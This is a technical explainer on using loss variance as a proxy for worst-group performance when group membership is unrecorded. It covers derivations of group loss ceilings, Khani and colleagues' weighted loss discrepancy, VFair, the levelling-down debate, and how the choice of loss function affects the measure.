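# Using the variance of per-example losses as a proxy for worst-group performance when group membership is unknown

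## Unrecorded groups and the idea of watching the spread of losses

Loss variance measures how unevenly a machine-learning model's errors fall across examples. Fairness researchers use it as a proxy for how badly the model does for the group of people it serves worst. Measuring that directly requires a record of who belongs to which group, which often does not exist. An auditor can compute loss variance from only the model's predictions and the correct answers.

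### How an average hides a group

The per-example loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. For a model that predicts house prices, it might be the squared error. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is often the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss.

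A group is any subset of the population, whether or not anyone has named it. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) defines a group as a function that returns 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The function can depend on the correct answer as well as on a person's features, so "applicants who would have repaid the loan" is a group, as is "women over sixty". The group size, written $p$, is the group's share of the population. The gap is the difference in average loss between two groups, or between a group and the whole population. The worst-group loss is the highest average loss among the groups considered, so it means little without a list of those groups. If every subset counts, the worst group is the single example with the highest loss.

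Speech recognition is the standard example. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts from recognisers that have high overall accuracy but systematically high error rates on minority accents. An invented example shows how both can be true. It compares three candidate models when 95% of speakers have the common accent and the loss is the share of words the recogniser gets wrong.

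| Model | Loss, common accent (95%) | Loss, minority accent (5%) | Average loss | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.1200 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.1155 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.1205 | 0.21 |

Model A gets 88% of words right on average, but only half of them right for the one speaker in twenty who has the less common accent. ERM selects Model B, which is even worse for this minority, because every speaker counts equally and the majority has nineteen times as many speakers. A 0.01 reduction in loss for the common accent therefore offsets an increase of up to 0.19 for the other. Compared with A, Model C would cut the worst-group loss from 0.50 to 0.32 and raise the average loss by only 0.0005, but ERM ranks it last because of that increase.

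Hashimoto and colleagues call this pattern representation disparity, and they list earlier work that observed it in face recognition, language identification, grammatical parsing and video captioning. They also show in a simulation that the disparity can grow. Two groups of equal size begin with similar, high accuracy. Users leave in proportion to the errors they encounter, and the developer retrains the model by ERM on those who remain. Random fluctuations leave one group slightly smaller, so the next model fits that group slightly worse and more of its members leave. After 500 rounds, the training data contain almost nobody from that group and its loss is high, so a developer who checked for gaps only at launch would have missed the problem.

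### Why the membership column is empty

If the records included accent, comparing the average loss for each accent would make all of this easy to see. The records usually don't include it, for several unrelated reasons.

One reason group membership goes unrecorded is that the law forbids asking about it. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor generally may not ask applicants for their sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. A lender may ask as part of a formal self-test of its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. For loans secured by the applicant's home, it must ask, so that regulators can monitor mortgage lending. The regulation also provides for some collection in small-business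 credit. But a company that builds a scoring model for credit cards will normally have no race column in its data.

The ban was still in place in July 2026, when the CFPB restated it in its manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). In April 2026 the CFPB had removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise liability of that kind. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. In May, according to the CFPB's overview of *12 CFR Part 1002*, it also dropped the finer categories of race and ethnicity from the small-business data, along with information on pricing and reasons for denial. US lenders now have less reason under ECOA to look for unintended gaps between groups, and they have no more data to help them do so.

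European law, by contrast, restricts the processing of certain data in every sector. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* lists the categories in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing any of these except in limited circumstances. Age and sex are not on the list, so a European firm can more easily compare men with women than one ethnic group with another.

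The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, moves that permission into a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The extension does not create a duty to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions, including security measures, a ban on passing the data to others, and deletion once the bias has been corrected. The firm must also record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. A firm that wants to process ethnic origin therefore has to consider methods that do not need it, such as loss variance. Changes to the GDPR itself are still only proposals. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating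 stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had just agreed their negotiating position.

Even where asking is legal, people may not answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete group data, gives the examples of patients who leave their gender out of health surveys because the question seems intrusive or irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex. According to a figure the paper cites, 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. Partial records like these can be worse for an auditor than no records, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

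Many services never ask users for demographic information. Hashimoto and colleagues give speech recognition and machine translation as examples, and add a harder problem, which is that it may be unclear in advance which groups need protection. The usual demographic categories can miss the division that matters. In software that flags toxic comments, that division may be dialect, according to the survey. A standard category can also be uninformative, as age is in a dataset of students who are nearly all the same age.

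Khani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy population in which every person has a colour and a height, both treated as sensitive, and some people also wear hats. The average loss is 0.5 for every combination of colour and height, but 1 for people who wear hats. An auditor with perfect records of only colour and height would report no gap, even though every hat-wearer has the maximum possible loss.

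### Similar losses leave no room for a badly served group

A group's average loss lies within the range of its members' losses. If every loss in the population falls between 0.10 and 0.14, then every group's average does too, and no two groups' averages can differ by more than 0.04. This holds however the population is divided, whether by accent, by hats or by a trait that nobody has recorded or thought of yet.

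Real losses never bunch so neatly, and one stray example would ruin a rule based on the full range. Loss variance is the more forgiving version. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $\bar{\ell}$ for the average over $n$ examples. Then

$$\text{loss variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2 .$$

The square root of the variance, the loss standard deviation, is in the same units as the loss, so it is easier to compare with a gap. In the hat example it is 0.5, the largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1. The auditor could have computed it without any records and would have seen that something was wrong. In the speech example, assume for simplicity that every speaker has exactly the average loss of their accent group. The loss standard deviations of models A, B and C are then 0.087, 0.111 and 0.046. Ranking the models from lowest to highest standard deviation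 gives C, A, B. A comparison by accent would give the same order, while ERM gives the reverse.

A few stray examples can have high losses without raising the variance much, and so can a small group. Low loss variance therefore limits the average loss of a small group less tightly than that of a large one.

A low loss variance is evidence that large groups fare alike, but a high variance is little more than grounds for suspecting that they don't. Losses differ for many reasons unrelated to who is speaking, such as a passing lorry, a mumbled word, or a sentence that would puzzle anyone. If these difficulties affect all accents equally, the loss variance can be high while the gap between accents is zero.

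A low loss variance also doesn't show that a model is accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, describe a model that predicts about 0.5 for every example when the targets are 0 or 1. Each squared error is then close to 0.25, and the loss variance is close to zero. The model treats all groups equally, but its predictions are useless for all of them. Reports of the loss variance therefore need to include the average loss as well.

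### From generalisation bounds to fairness

The habit of penalising variance is older than its use for fairness, and it began as an answer to a different question. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, wanted to choose models that would generalise, meaning that they would do as well on new data as on the training sample. The average loss on a sample is only an estimate of the true average. The best-known guarantee on its accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality, gives every candidate model the same margin of error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A sharper result, Bennett's inequality, gives a narrower margin to models whose losses vary less, but it depends on the true variance, which nobody can observe. Maurer and Pontil proved a version that uses the variance $V_n$ measured on the sample. They then proposed to choose the model that minimises

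$$\bar{\ell} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{V_n}{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the variance penalty and $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM. When some optimal model has zero loss variance, the excess loss of their method falls like $1/n$, and they construct a case where that of ERM can fall no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, and constants aside, that is the difference between 0.0001 and 0.01.

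This argument does not involve groups of people. Because of the division by $n$, the penalty for a fixed $\lambda$ shrinks as data accumulate. That is appropriate for sampling error, which also shrinks with more data. But a performance gap between two accents does not close because the developer has collected ten times as many recordings in the same proportions, so using the variance to protect groups needed a separate justification.

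In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues posed the problem of keeping the worst-group loss low when the population is a mixture of groups whose number, sizes and membership are all unknown to the developer. The standard comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. Their own solution was distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains the model against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. To set that limit, the developer has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group.

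A year later Khani and colleagues connected the two lines of work. They proved that the loss variance, already familiar from generalisation bounds, limits how far any group's average loss can be from the population average, with a looser limit for smaller groups. The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the loss variance into the spread within groups and the spread between the groups' averages. Neither part can be negative, so the spread between groups cannot exceed the loss variance.

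Khani and colleagues' training experiments added the variance to the usual objective as an extra term. Wang, Li and colleagues made reducing the spread of losses the main objective of their method, VFair, which minimizes the standard deviation of the losses among models whose average loss is about as low as ERM can make it. The condition on the average excludes the constant predictor. They argue that a developer who does not know which attributes will matter at test time is safest if every possible group has the same loss, which means making the individual losses similar. They note that their approach resembles Maurer and Pontil's formula but say their motive is different. Unlike Hashimoto and colleagues, they do not require the developer to guess the size of the smallest group.

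## What low loss variance guarantees for every group

A group's loss can exceed a limit that the average loss meets. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses some intensive-care alarms, with a statistical guarantee that limits the average risk of an unsafe suppression to 5%. The average risk stayed within that limit in all three runs. But in the 6% of cases that lacked a usable pulse signal, the risk was 2.6 times as high as in cases with complete signals, and it exceeded the limit in two runs. The dataset identifies neither the patient nor the hospital, so the researchers could check only this one way of dividing the cases.

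The mean and standard deviation of the per-example losses together give an upper bound on the loss of every group, including groups whose membership is unknown.

### Deriving the ceiling

Write $\mu$ for the population's average loss and $\sigma$ for its loss standard deviation. Take any group of size $p$, and let $d$ be its average loss minus $\mu$. The law of total variance splits $\sigma^2$ into within-group and between-group variance. If we divide the population into this group and everyone else,

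$$\sigma^2 = \text{within-group variance} + p\,d^2 + (1-p)\,d_{\text{rest}}^2 ,$$

where $d_{\text{rest}}$ is the average loss of everyone else minus $\mu$. The two differences have to balance, $p\,d + (1-p)\,d_{\text{rest}} = 0$, because $\mu$ is the weighted average of the two groups' losses. So $d_{\text{rest}} = -p\,d/(1-p)$, and the between-group variance simplifies to $d^2\,p/(1-p)$. The within-group variance cannot be negative, which leaves

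$$|d| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

Khani and colleagues derive this in an appendix. Their main text uses the multiplier $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is simpler and slightly looser.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the group was chosen, so the inequality holds for all subsets at once. These include combinations of attributes, which an audit of one attribute at a time can miss. Khani and colleagues give an example in which a model has a low loss for black men and white women and a high loss for black women and white men. Comparing by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap. Suppose the four groups are equally large and the losses are 0.1 and 0.5. Then $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, so the inequality allows half the population to have an average loss of up to 0.5. Black women and white men together make up half the population and have exactly that average loss.

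Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 80% of examples, 0.4 on 15% and 0.9 on 5%. Its average loss is 0.185 and its average squared loss is 0.0725, so the loss variance is $0.0725 - 0.185^2 = 0.0383$ and the standard deviation is 0.196.

| Group size $p$ | Multiplier $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | Ceiling on the group's average loss | Highest average loss of any group this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.270 |
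| 0.1 | 3 | 0.772 | 0.650 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.13 | 0.900 |

The last column comes from filling the group with the examples that have the highest losses. A 10% group would contain all the examples with a loss of 0.9 and an equal number with a loss of 0.4, for an average of 0.65. An auditor who has every loss can do this calculation and will get a lower number than the ceiling. The ceiling is more useful to someone who has only the average and standard deviation, for instance from a published evaluation.

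No example in this population has a loss above 0.9, so the inequality's upper bound adds no information for a 1% group. The bound is informative only for groups larger than about 7% of the population.

Comparing two groups with each other needs a different multiplier. Let two disjoint groups have sizes $p_a$ and $p_b$ and average losses that differ by $D$. Their contribution to the between-group variance is smallest when they lie on opposite sides of $\mu$, at distances inversely proportional to their sizes. It then equals $D^2/(1/p_a + 1/p_b)$. The total variance must be at least this large, so

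$$|D| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{p_a}+\frac{1}{p_b}} .$$

The multiplier is 2 for two halves of the population, which limits the gap in the example to 0.391. It is 4.47 for two groups of 10%, which raises the limit to 0.875. This is more than the difference between the lowest and highest loss, so the inequality doesn't help compare two groups this small.

### When a group reaches the ceiling

The derivation dropped only the within-group variance, so the inequality is exact when losses are constant within the group and constant outside it. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives this two-valued distribution for any mean and variance. With the example's mean and variance and a 10% group, every group member has a loss of 0.772 and everyone else has a loss of 0.120. The population above has the same mean and variance, but none of its 10% groups has an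 average loss above 0.65, so someone who knows only the mean and variance cannot tell the two populations apart.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, proves that across all loss distributions with a given mean and variance, the highest possible average loss for the worst share $\beta$ of examples is exactly the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ standard deviations. So no formula that uses only the mean and variance can give a tighter upper bound.

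Other information can lower the ceiling. For example, if losses are never negative, as with squared error, a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the population cannot have an average loss above $\mu/p$. Otherwise, the rest of the population would need negative losses to bring the overall average down to $\mu$. In the example, this lowers the ceiling for half the population from 0.381 to 0.370. For a 10% group, $\mu/p$ is 1.85, which is too high to lower the ceiling.

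For a group of one person among $n$, $p = 1/n$, and the formula above limits that person's loss to at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. In a dataset of 10,000 people, one person's loss could therefore be almost 100 standard deviations above the average, so low loss variance offers an individual almost no protection. *How Deviant Can You Be?* (Goroncy and Rychlik, 2006) traces this single-observation bound to papers from 1935 and 1936, although it is usually credited to the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1968.

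### Why a high variance does not reveal a gap

Suppose a lottery assigns 1,000 of 10,000 people to a group, with the losses from the running example. In about 95 draws out of 100, the group's average loss will be within 0.012 of 0.185. The loss variance is 0.0383 whether the group is drawn by lottery or is the worst-served tenth. Nearly all of that variance is within groups for the lottery group, while for the worst-served tenth, 0.0240 is between groups and 0.0143 is within them. Because the total doesn't depend on the grouping, it can't show how much of the spread lies between men and women, or between two accents.

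A fall in the variance doesn't show that the gap between two particular groups has narrowed. Suppose two groups are the same size, and in each, half the members have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 0.4. Both groups average 0.2, and the standard deviation of the losses is 0.2. A new model gives everyone in one group a loss of 0.1 and everyone in the other a loss of 0.3. The average loss is still 0.2 and the standard deviation has halved to 0.1, but a gap of 0.2 has opened between the groups, and the worst-group loss has risen from 0.2 to 0.3.

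The guarantee still holds. Under the old model, the ceiling for half the population was 0.4, and the half with a loss of 0.4 reached it. Under the new model, the ceiling is 0.3. The worst possible half is better off, but one of the two groups that someone might care about is worse off. A reduction in loss variance therefore does not establish a reduction in, say, racial disparity, and should not be reported as one.

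### Maximum weighted loss discrepancy

Khani and colleagues build their theory around a quantity that covers all groups at once, the maximum weighted loss discrepancy (MWLD). For each group, take the absolute difference between its average loss and the population's, and multiply it by a weight $w(g)$ between 0 and 1. MWLD is the largest result over all groups:

$$\text{MWLD}(w) = \max_g \; w(g)\,\bigl|\,\text{average loss of } g - \mu\,\bigr| .$$

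The weights determine how much each group affects MWLD. With a weight of 1 for a few named groups and 0 for all others, MWLD becomes an ordinary fairness audit. With a weight of 1 for every group above a minimum size, it corresponds to the goal of Hashimoto and colleagues. Khani and colleagues study weights that decrease smoothly as groups get smaller, $w(g) = p^k$, where a smaller $k$ gives small groups more weight.

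Loss variance corresponds to $k = 1/2$. A 10% group then has a weight of 0.32 and a 1% group a weight of 0.1. Write $M$ for the MWLD with these weights. Khani and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that for losses between 0 and 1,

$$M \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; M\sqrt{2 - 4\ln M} .$$

The left-hand side is the group ceiling again, multiplied through by $\sqrt{p}$. The right-hand side is new, and its proof runs in the opposite direction, from groups to individuals. Let $P$ be the share of the population whose loss exceeds the average by at least $u$. These people form a group whose average excess is at least $u$, so $\sqrt{P}\,u \le M$ and therefore $P \le M^2/u^2$. A small $M$ therefore means that few people can have losses far above the average. The same argument covers losses far below it. Adding up these limits over all values of $u$ gives a limit on the variance.

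In the running example, the group that attains the maximum is the 5% with a loss of 0.9. Its loss differs from the average by 0.715 and its weight is 0.224, so $M$ is 0.160. By Proposition 2, the standard deviation lies between 0.160 and 0.488, and its actual value is 0.196.

The right-hand inequality implies that a high variance guarantees a gap for some group. In the example, the standard deviation of 0.196 alone is enough to show that $M$ is at least 0.053. This doesn't contradict the lottery, because the group can be any subset, including just the examples the model got wrong. Khani and colleagues' theory counts such a subset as a group, but its members may have nothing in common that a regulator or a user would recognise.

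MWLD also limits how much the average loss can rise when the mix of users changes. Khani and colleagues show that if a group's share of users grows from $p$ to $w(g)$, while the loss distributions inside and outside the group stay the same, the new average loss is at most $\mu + \text{MWLD}(w)$. With square-root weights, if a group grows from 1% to 10% of users, or from 4% to 20%, the average loss rises by at most one standard deviation. In the example, the new average could not exceed 0.381. A company launching a product in a new region could use this bound without knowing which group will grow, as long as the model performs as well as before on each kind of user.

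### Why tiny groups cannot count fully

Giving every group a weight of 1, however small the group, would be more reassuring, but Khani and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that the resulting quantity can't be reliably estimated. If losses range from 0 to 1 and some possible examples attain each extreme, no estimator can reach a set accuracy and confidence with a number of examples fixed in advance.

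The proof constructs a problem that a sample will probably miss. It starts with a population in which every group's average loss is less than 0.5 away from the overall average. It then replaces one person in a million, half of them with people whose loss is 0 and half with people whose loss is 1. Wherever the new overall average falls between 0 and 1, at least one of these two tiny groups has an average loss at least 0.5 away from it. But a random sample of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of containing nobody from either group. In that case, the data look the same as if no one had been replaced, so no calculation on them can show whether the problem exists. The same argument works for larger samples if the two groups are made rarer.

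If smaller groups get smaller weights, a group too rare to appear in the sample has little effect on the result, which makes estimation possible. A claim to have protected "every group" therefore needs either a minimum group size or a multiplier that grows as the group shrinks.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed VFair, prove a guarantee without either. Their Theorem 1 states that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is at most a constant times the loss standard deviation, however someone divides the data. The constant appears only in the proof. For $N$ examples it is

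$$N\sqrt{\frac{N(N-1)}{2}} ,$$

which grows roughly with the square of $N$. The proof starts from the fact that no gap between groups can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest individual loss. It then replaces that one difference with the sum of the differences between all pairs of examples, which is enormously larger. For 10,000 examples the constant is about 71 million. With a standard deviation of 0.196, the theorem limits the gap to 14 million, when the losses in question differ by at most 0.8.

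Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is "not a very tight bound". It could be far tighter even without any assumption about group size. Two groups of one person each have $p_a = p_b = 1/N$, so the inequality for two disjoint groups gives a multiplier of $\sqrt{2N}$, or 141 for 10,000 examples. The theorem does show that zero variance means zero gap, but for any variance a real model is likely to have, anyone who wants a number should use the inequality that includes group size. Evidence that VFair works in practice has to come from its experiments.

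### Equal losses can be equally bad

So far we have considered how far a group's loss can be from the average, but people usually care as much about how high that loss is. We can compare two models on two groups of equal size, where everyone in a group has the same loss.

| Model | Losses of the two groups | Average | Standard deviation | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
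| Unequal | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The equal model has no gap between groups and no loss variance, so someone who selects for low variance alone will choose it, even though it performs worse for every person.

Adding the average back in sometimes helps. For a group of half the population, the ceiling is $\mu + \sigma$, which is 0.35 for the equal model and 0.30 for the unequal one, so the order is correct. For a group of 10%, the ceiling is $\mu + 3\sigma$, which is 0.35 for the equal model and 0.50 for the unequal one, so the equal model looks better. The average and standard deviation can't rule out a tenth of the population with an average loss of 0.50, although nobody in this case has a loss above 0.30. The equal model has the lower ceiling for any group smaller than about 31% of the population. A developer who wants to protect small hidden groups by comparing these ceilings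 can therefore choose a model that is worse for everyone.

Something similar happens with real data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes attempts to remove demographic information from what a model learns about chest X-rays. Fairness gaps sometimes shrank, even to zero, because the model had become worse at diagnosis.

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that machine-learning researchers do this unintentionally because they measure fairness as a difference between groups. When they applied standard fairness software to a dataset of incomes, it reached parity partly by raising the disadvantaged group's figures and partly by lowering the advantaged group's. A lower figure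 for one group isn't necessarily levelling down, since the loss may have been necessary for the other group's gain. But researchers usually report only the difference, so readers can't see who gained and who lost. The harm isn't always confined to the advantaged group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

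### Equality or the position of the worst-off

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether the equal model has anything to recommend it. A strict egalitarian holds that equality is good in itself, so the equal model is better in at least that respect, even if no one benefits. The levelling-down objection is that a model can't be better in any respect if it is better for no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an extreme illustration from the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, so keeping the passengers equal means letting all three drown.

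Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality. They can reply that the equal model is better in one respect but much worse overall, and choose the unequal one. Christiano and Braynen themselves interpret the principle of equality so that it favours states in which everyone is better off. Campbell Brown holds that the critics must first explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect".

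One can also value equality for its effects, such as less stigma or conflict. The case for closing a gap then depends on evidence that closing it has those effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers of machine-learning systems rarely have such evidence, and so can rarely justify levelling down in practice. The case for levelling down looks especially weak in medicine, because making a cancer test worse for one group means missing cancers in that group without finding any more in another.

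Rawls's difference principle avoids the objection because it allows inequality that benefits the worst-off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) applies the principle to models by measuring the lowest accuracy among the groups. The corresponding measure for losses is the highest group loss. The unequal model is better by this measure, with 0.30 against 0.35 for the other model.

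This standard also has a drawback. Rawls's rule would rank a third model with losses of 0.29 and 0.29 above the one with losses of 0.10 and 0.30. The worst-off group's loss would fall by only 0.01, while the other group's would almost triple. Many people would reject that trade, even though it isn't levelling down, since one group gains. Prioritarians can justify rejecting it because they count benefits to everyone and give extra weight to the worse-off, so a large enough harm to one group can outweigh a tiny benefit to another.

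Loss variance measures how unequal the losses are, which is what an egalitarian cares about. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as Rawlsian fairness, but they set out to minimise the disparity between groups, which Rawls's principle does not require reducing for its own sake. VFair also constrains the average loss, so it would still rule out the equal model if an average of 0.20 were achievable.

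Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with a minimum standard that every group must meet, an approach they call levelling up. Checking that standard directly requires records of who belongs to which group. Without those records, a developer can use the ceiling instead. For example, a developer might decide that no group as large as 10% should have an average loss above 0.5, and accept only models for which $\mu + 3\sigma$ is at most 0.5. Both the equal and the unequal model pass this test, though the unequal one passes narrowly. The developer will then choose the model with the lower average loss, which is better for everybody.

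## Choosing the loss whose variance is measured

A developer who wants the average loss to be at most 0.5 in every group that makes up a tenth of the population must also specify which loss. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this limit lets a group receive wrong answers half the time. Log loss makes the limit stricter, because a model that gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 and fails. With squared error, the same uninformative model has a loss of 0.25 and passes. The choice of loss matters even more for the variance, because with zero-one loss the variance is completely determined by the average and so adds no information.

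### Zero-one loss repeats the error rate

Suppose a classifier gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong. Every loss is 0 or 1, so squaring the losses changes nothing, and the average squared loss is also $e$. The loss variance is therefore

$$e - e^2 = e(1-e).$$

Anyone who knows the accuracy can work out the variance without looking at a single loss.

Two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of examples in a population with a 10% minority. The first has the same error rate in the minority and the majority. The second is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. Both have a zero-one loss variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3, but the variance is entirely within groups for the first classifier and entirely between groups for the second.

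The ceiling from the mean and standard deviation doesn't help either. For a 10% group it is $0.1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1$, which no group can exceed under zero-one loss anyway. For half the population it is 0.4, but the error rate alone gives a limit of 0.2, reached when all the errors fall in that half. In general, the worst possible group of size $p$ has an error rate of $e/p$, or 1 if the group is small enough to consist entirely of errors, and the ceiling is never lower than that.

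Penalizing the variance of the 0-1 loss would also be useless in training. Below 50% error, the variance falls as the error rate falls, and ERM on this loss already minimizes the error rate. Above 50%, the variance falls as the error rate rises, reaching zero when the classifier is always wrong, so the penalty would favor more mistakes.

### Log loss varies even when the prediction is right

Log loss depends on the probability the model gave to the right answer, so two models with the same accuracy can have different loss variances. But some of the variance comes from randomness in the outcomes.

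Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a probability $q$ of repaying, and the true probability is $r$. The loss will be $-\ln q$ if the applicant repays and $-\ln(1-q)$ if not. These two values differ by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, ignoring the sign. A quantity that takes one of two values, with probabilities $r$ and $1-r$, has a variance of $r(1-r)$ times the squared difference between them. So the variance of the log loss for this applicant is

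$$r(1-r)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 .$$

If $q$ and $r$ are both 0.9, the variance is 0.4345, even though no other prediction would have a lower average loss. If the model predicts 0.5, the variance is zero whatever the true probability is.

The variance of the log loss when the predicted probabilities are correct is called varentropy in information theory, as in *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020). *A Note on the Shannon Entropy of Short Sequences* (de Oliveira and Ospina, 2018) shows that, for two possible outcomes, varentropy is zero at probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 and highest at about 0.083 and 0.917. The maximum is 0.439 in the units used here, so a correct predicted probability of 0.9 has almost the highest variance possible.

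Squared error behaves similarly. Its two possible values are $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, which differ by $2q-1$, so its variance is $r(1-r)(2q-1)^2$. The table gives both losses for predictions that match the true probability.

| Prediction | Average log loss | Variance of log loss | Average squared error | Variance of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.151 | 0.210 | 0.034 |
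| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.4345 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.209 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The average loss falls with each row of the table, while the variance rises and then falls. A model that has learned to tell good applicants from bad ones can therefore have a higher loss variance than one that has learned nothing, so a variance penalty works against this learning. Suppose the model cannot tell applicants apart and 90% of them repay. Adding the variance of the log loss to its average with a weight of 1 lowers the best predicted repayment probability from 0.9 to about 0.73. This raises the average log loss from 0.325 to 0.418 without making any group better off.

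One could try to calculate this chance variance and subtract it. Statisticians do something related when they test whether predictions are calibrated, meaning that among cases given a probability of 0.9, about 90% turn out that way. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes Spiegelhalter's z-test, which weights each difference between outcome and prediction by $1-2q$, so that confident predictions count most. The squared-error formula contains the same factor, apart from its sign.

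Subtracting the noise can also remove a real gap between groups, because outcomes that seem random given the model's inputs may depend on a group those inputs don't reveal. Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 chance of repayment for everyone, but half the applicants belong to a group that always repays and the other half to a group that repays 80% of the time. Overall, 90% repay, so the predictions are calibrated. The loss variance is 0.4345, the same as if every applicant had a 0.9 chance of repaying, but the average log loss is 0.105 in the first group and 0.545 in the second.

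Log loss also has no upper limit. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that example, and a few such mistakes can dominate the variance. The upper bound on a group's loss still holds, but the converse in Proposition 2, that a high variance guarantees a gap for some group, requires bounded losses. Khani and colleagues state it for losses up to 1, but their proof works for any maximum $L$, in which case the standard deviation is at most $M\sqrt{2+4\ln(L/M)}$. A developer can bound log loss by keeping predicted probabilities between, say, 0.01 and 0.99, which makes $L$ about 4.6.

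### Flatter losses and unchanged accuracy

In regression, developers often train and evaluate with the same loss. Wang and colleagues, for example, train on squared error and compare groups by their average squared error. Reducing the standard deviation of the per-example squared errors without changing their mean therefore lowers the upper bound on the group averages they report.

Losses in regression still vary by chance. If a model's errors follow the same normal distribution for everyone, centred on zero, the standard deviation of the squared errors is 1.41 times their average. The ceiling on the average loss of a 10% group is then more than five times the overall average, even though every group has the same expected loss. Squared error also ignores the direction of errors. A model that values every house in one district £20,000 too low and every house in another £20,000 too high has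 no loss variance, even though the low valuations put sellers in the first district at a disadvantage.

Classification adds another difficulty because developers usually train on log loss but judge the result by accuracy. With two possible answers, a prediction counts as correct if the model gives the right answer a probability above 0.5, which means a log loss below 0.693. Losses can change a lot without crossing that threshold. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of one and 75% of the other. A new model has the following effect.

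| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right answer when the classifier is correct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Probability given to the right answer when it is wrong | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average log loss | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Loss standard deviation | 0.537 | 0.196 |
| Gap in log loss | 0.301 | 0.110 |
| Accuracy in the two groups | 95% and 75% | 95% and 75% |

The standard deviation and the gap in log loss have both fallen by more than 60%, and the average hasn't risen. Yet every applicant gets the same decision as before. Wang and colleagues describe this as rotating the curve of sorted losses around the decision point, and use it to explain why VFair made regression models fairer but did little to reduce the accuracy gaps of classifiers.

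Their proof that nearly equal losses mean equal accuracy for every group has two cases. If all losses are far below the decision point, every group's accuracy is 100%. If all losses are close to it, they argue that every group's accuracy tends towards 50%. This holds only if chance decides which side of the decision point each example falls on. A model could give the right answer a probability of 0.51 for everyone in one half of the population and 0.49 for everyone in the other. The standard deviation of the loss would be only 0.02, but accuracy would be 100% in the first half and 0% in the second.

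Lowering the variance of the log loss cannot improve the guarantee on worst-group accuracy unless it also changes some of the classifier's decisions. Whatever the log losses are, one group could contain all the errors. For example, if a classifier is wrong 15% of the time, there is a group making up half the population with a 30% error rate.

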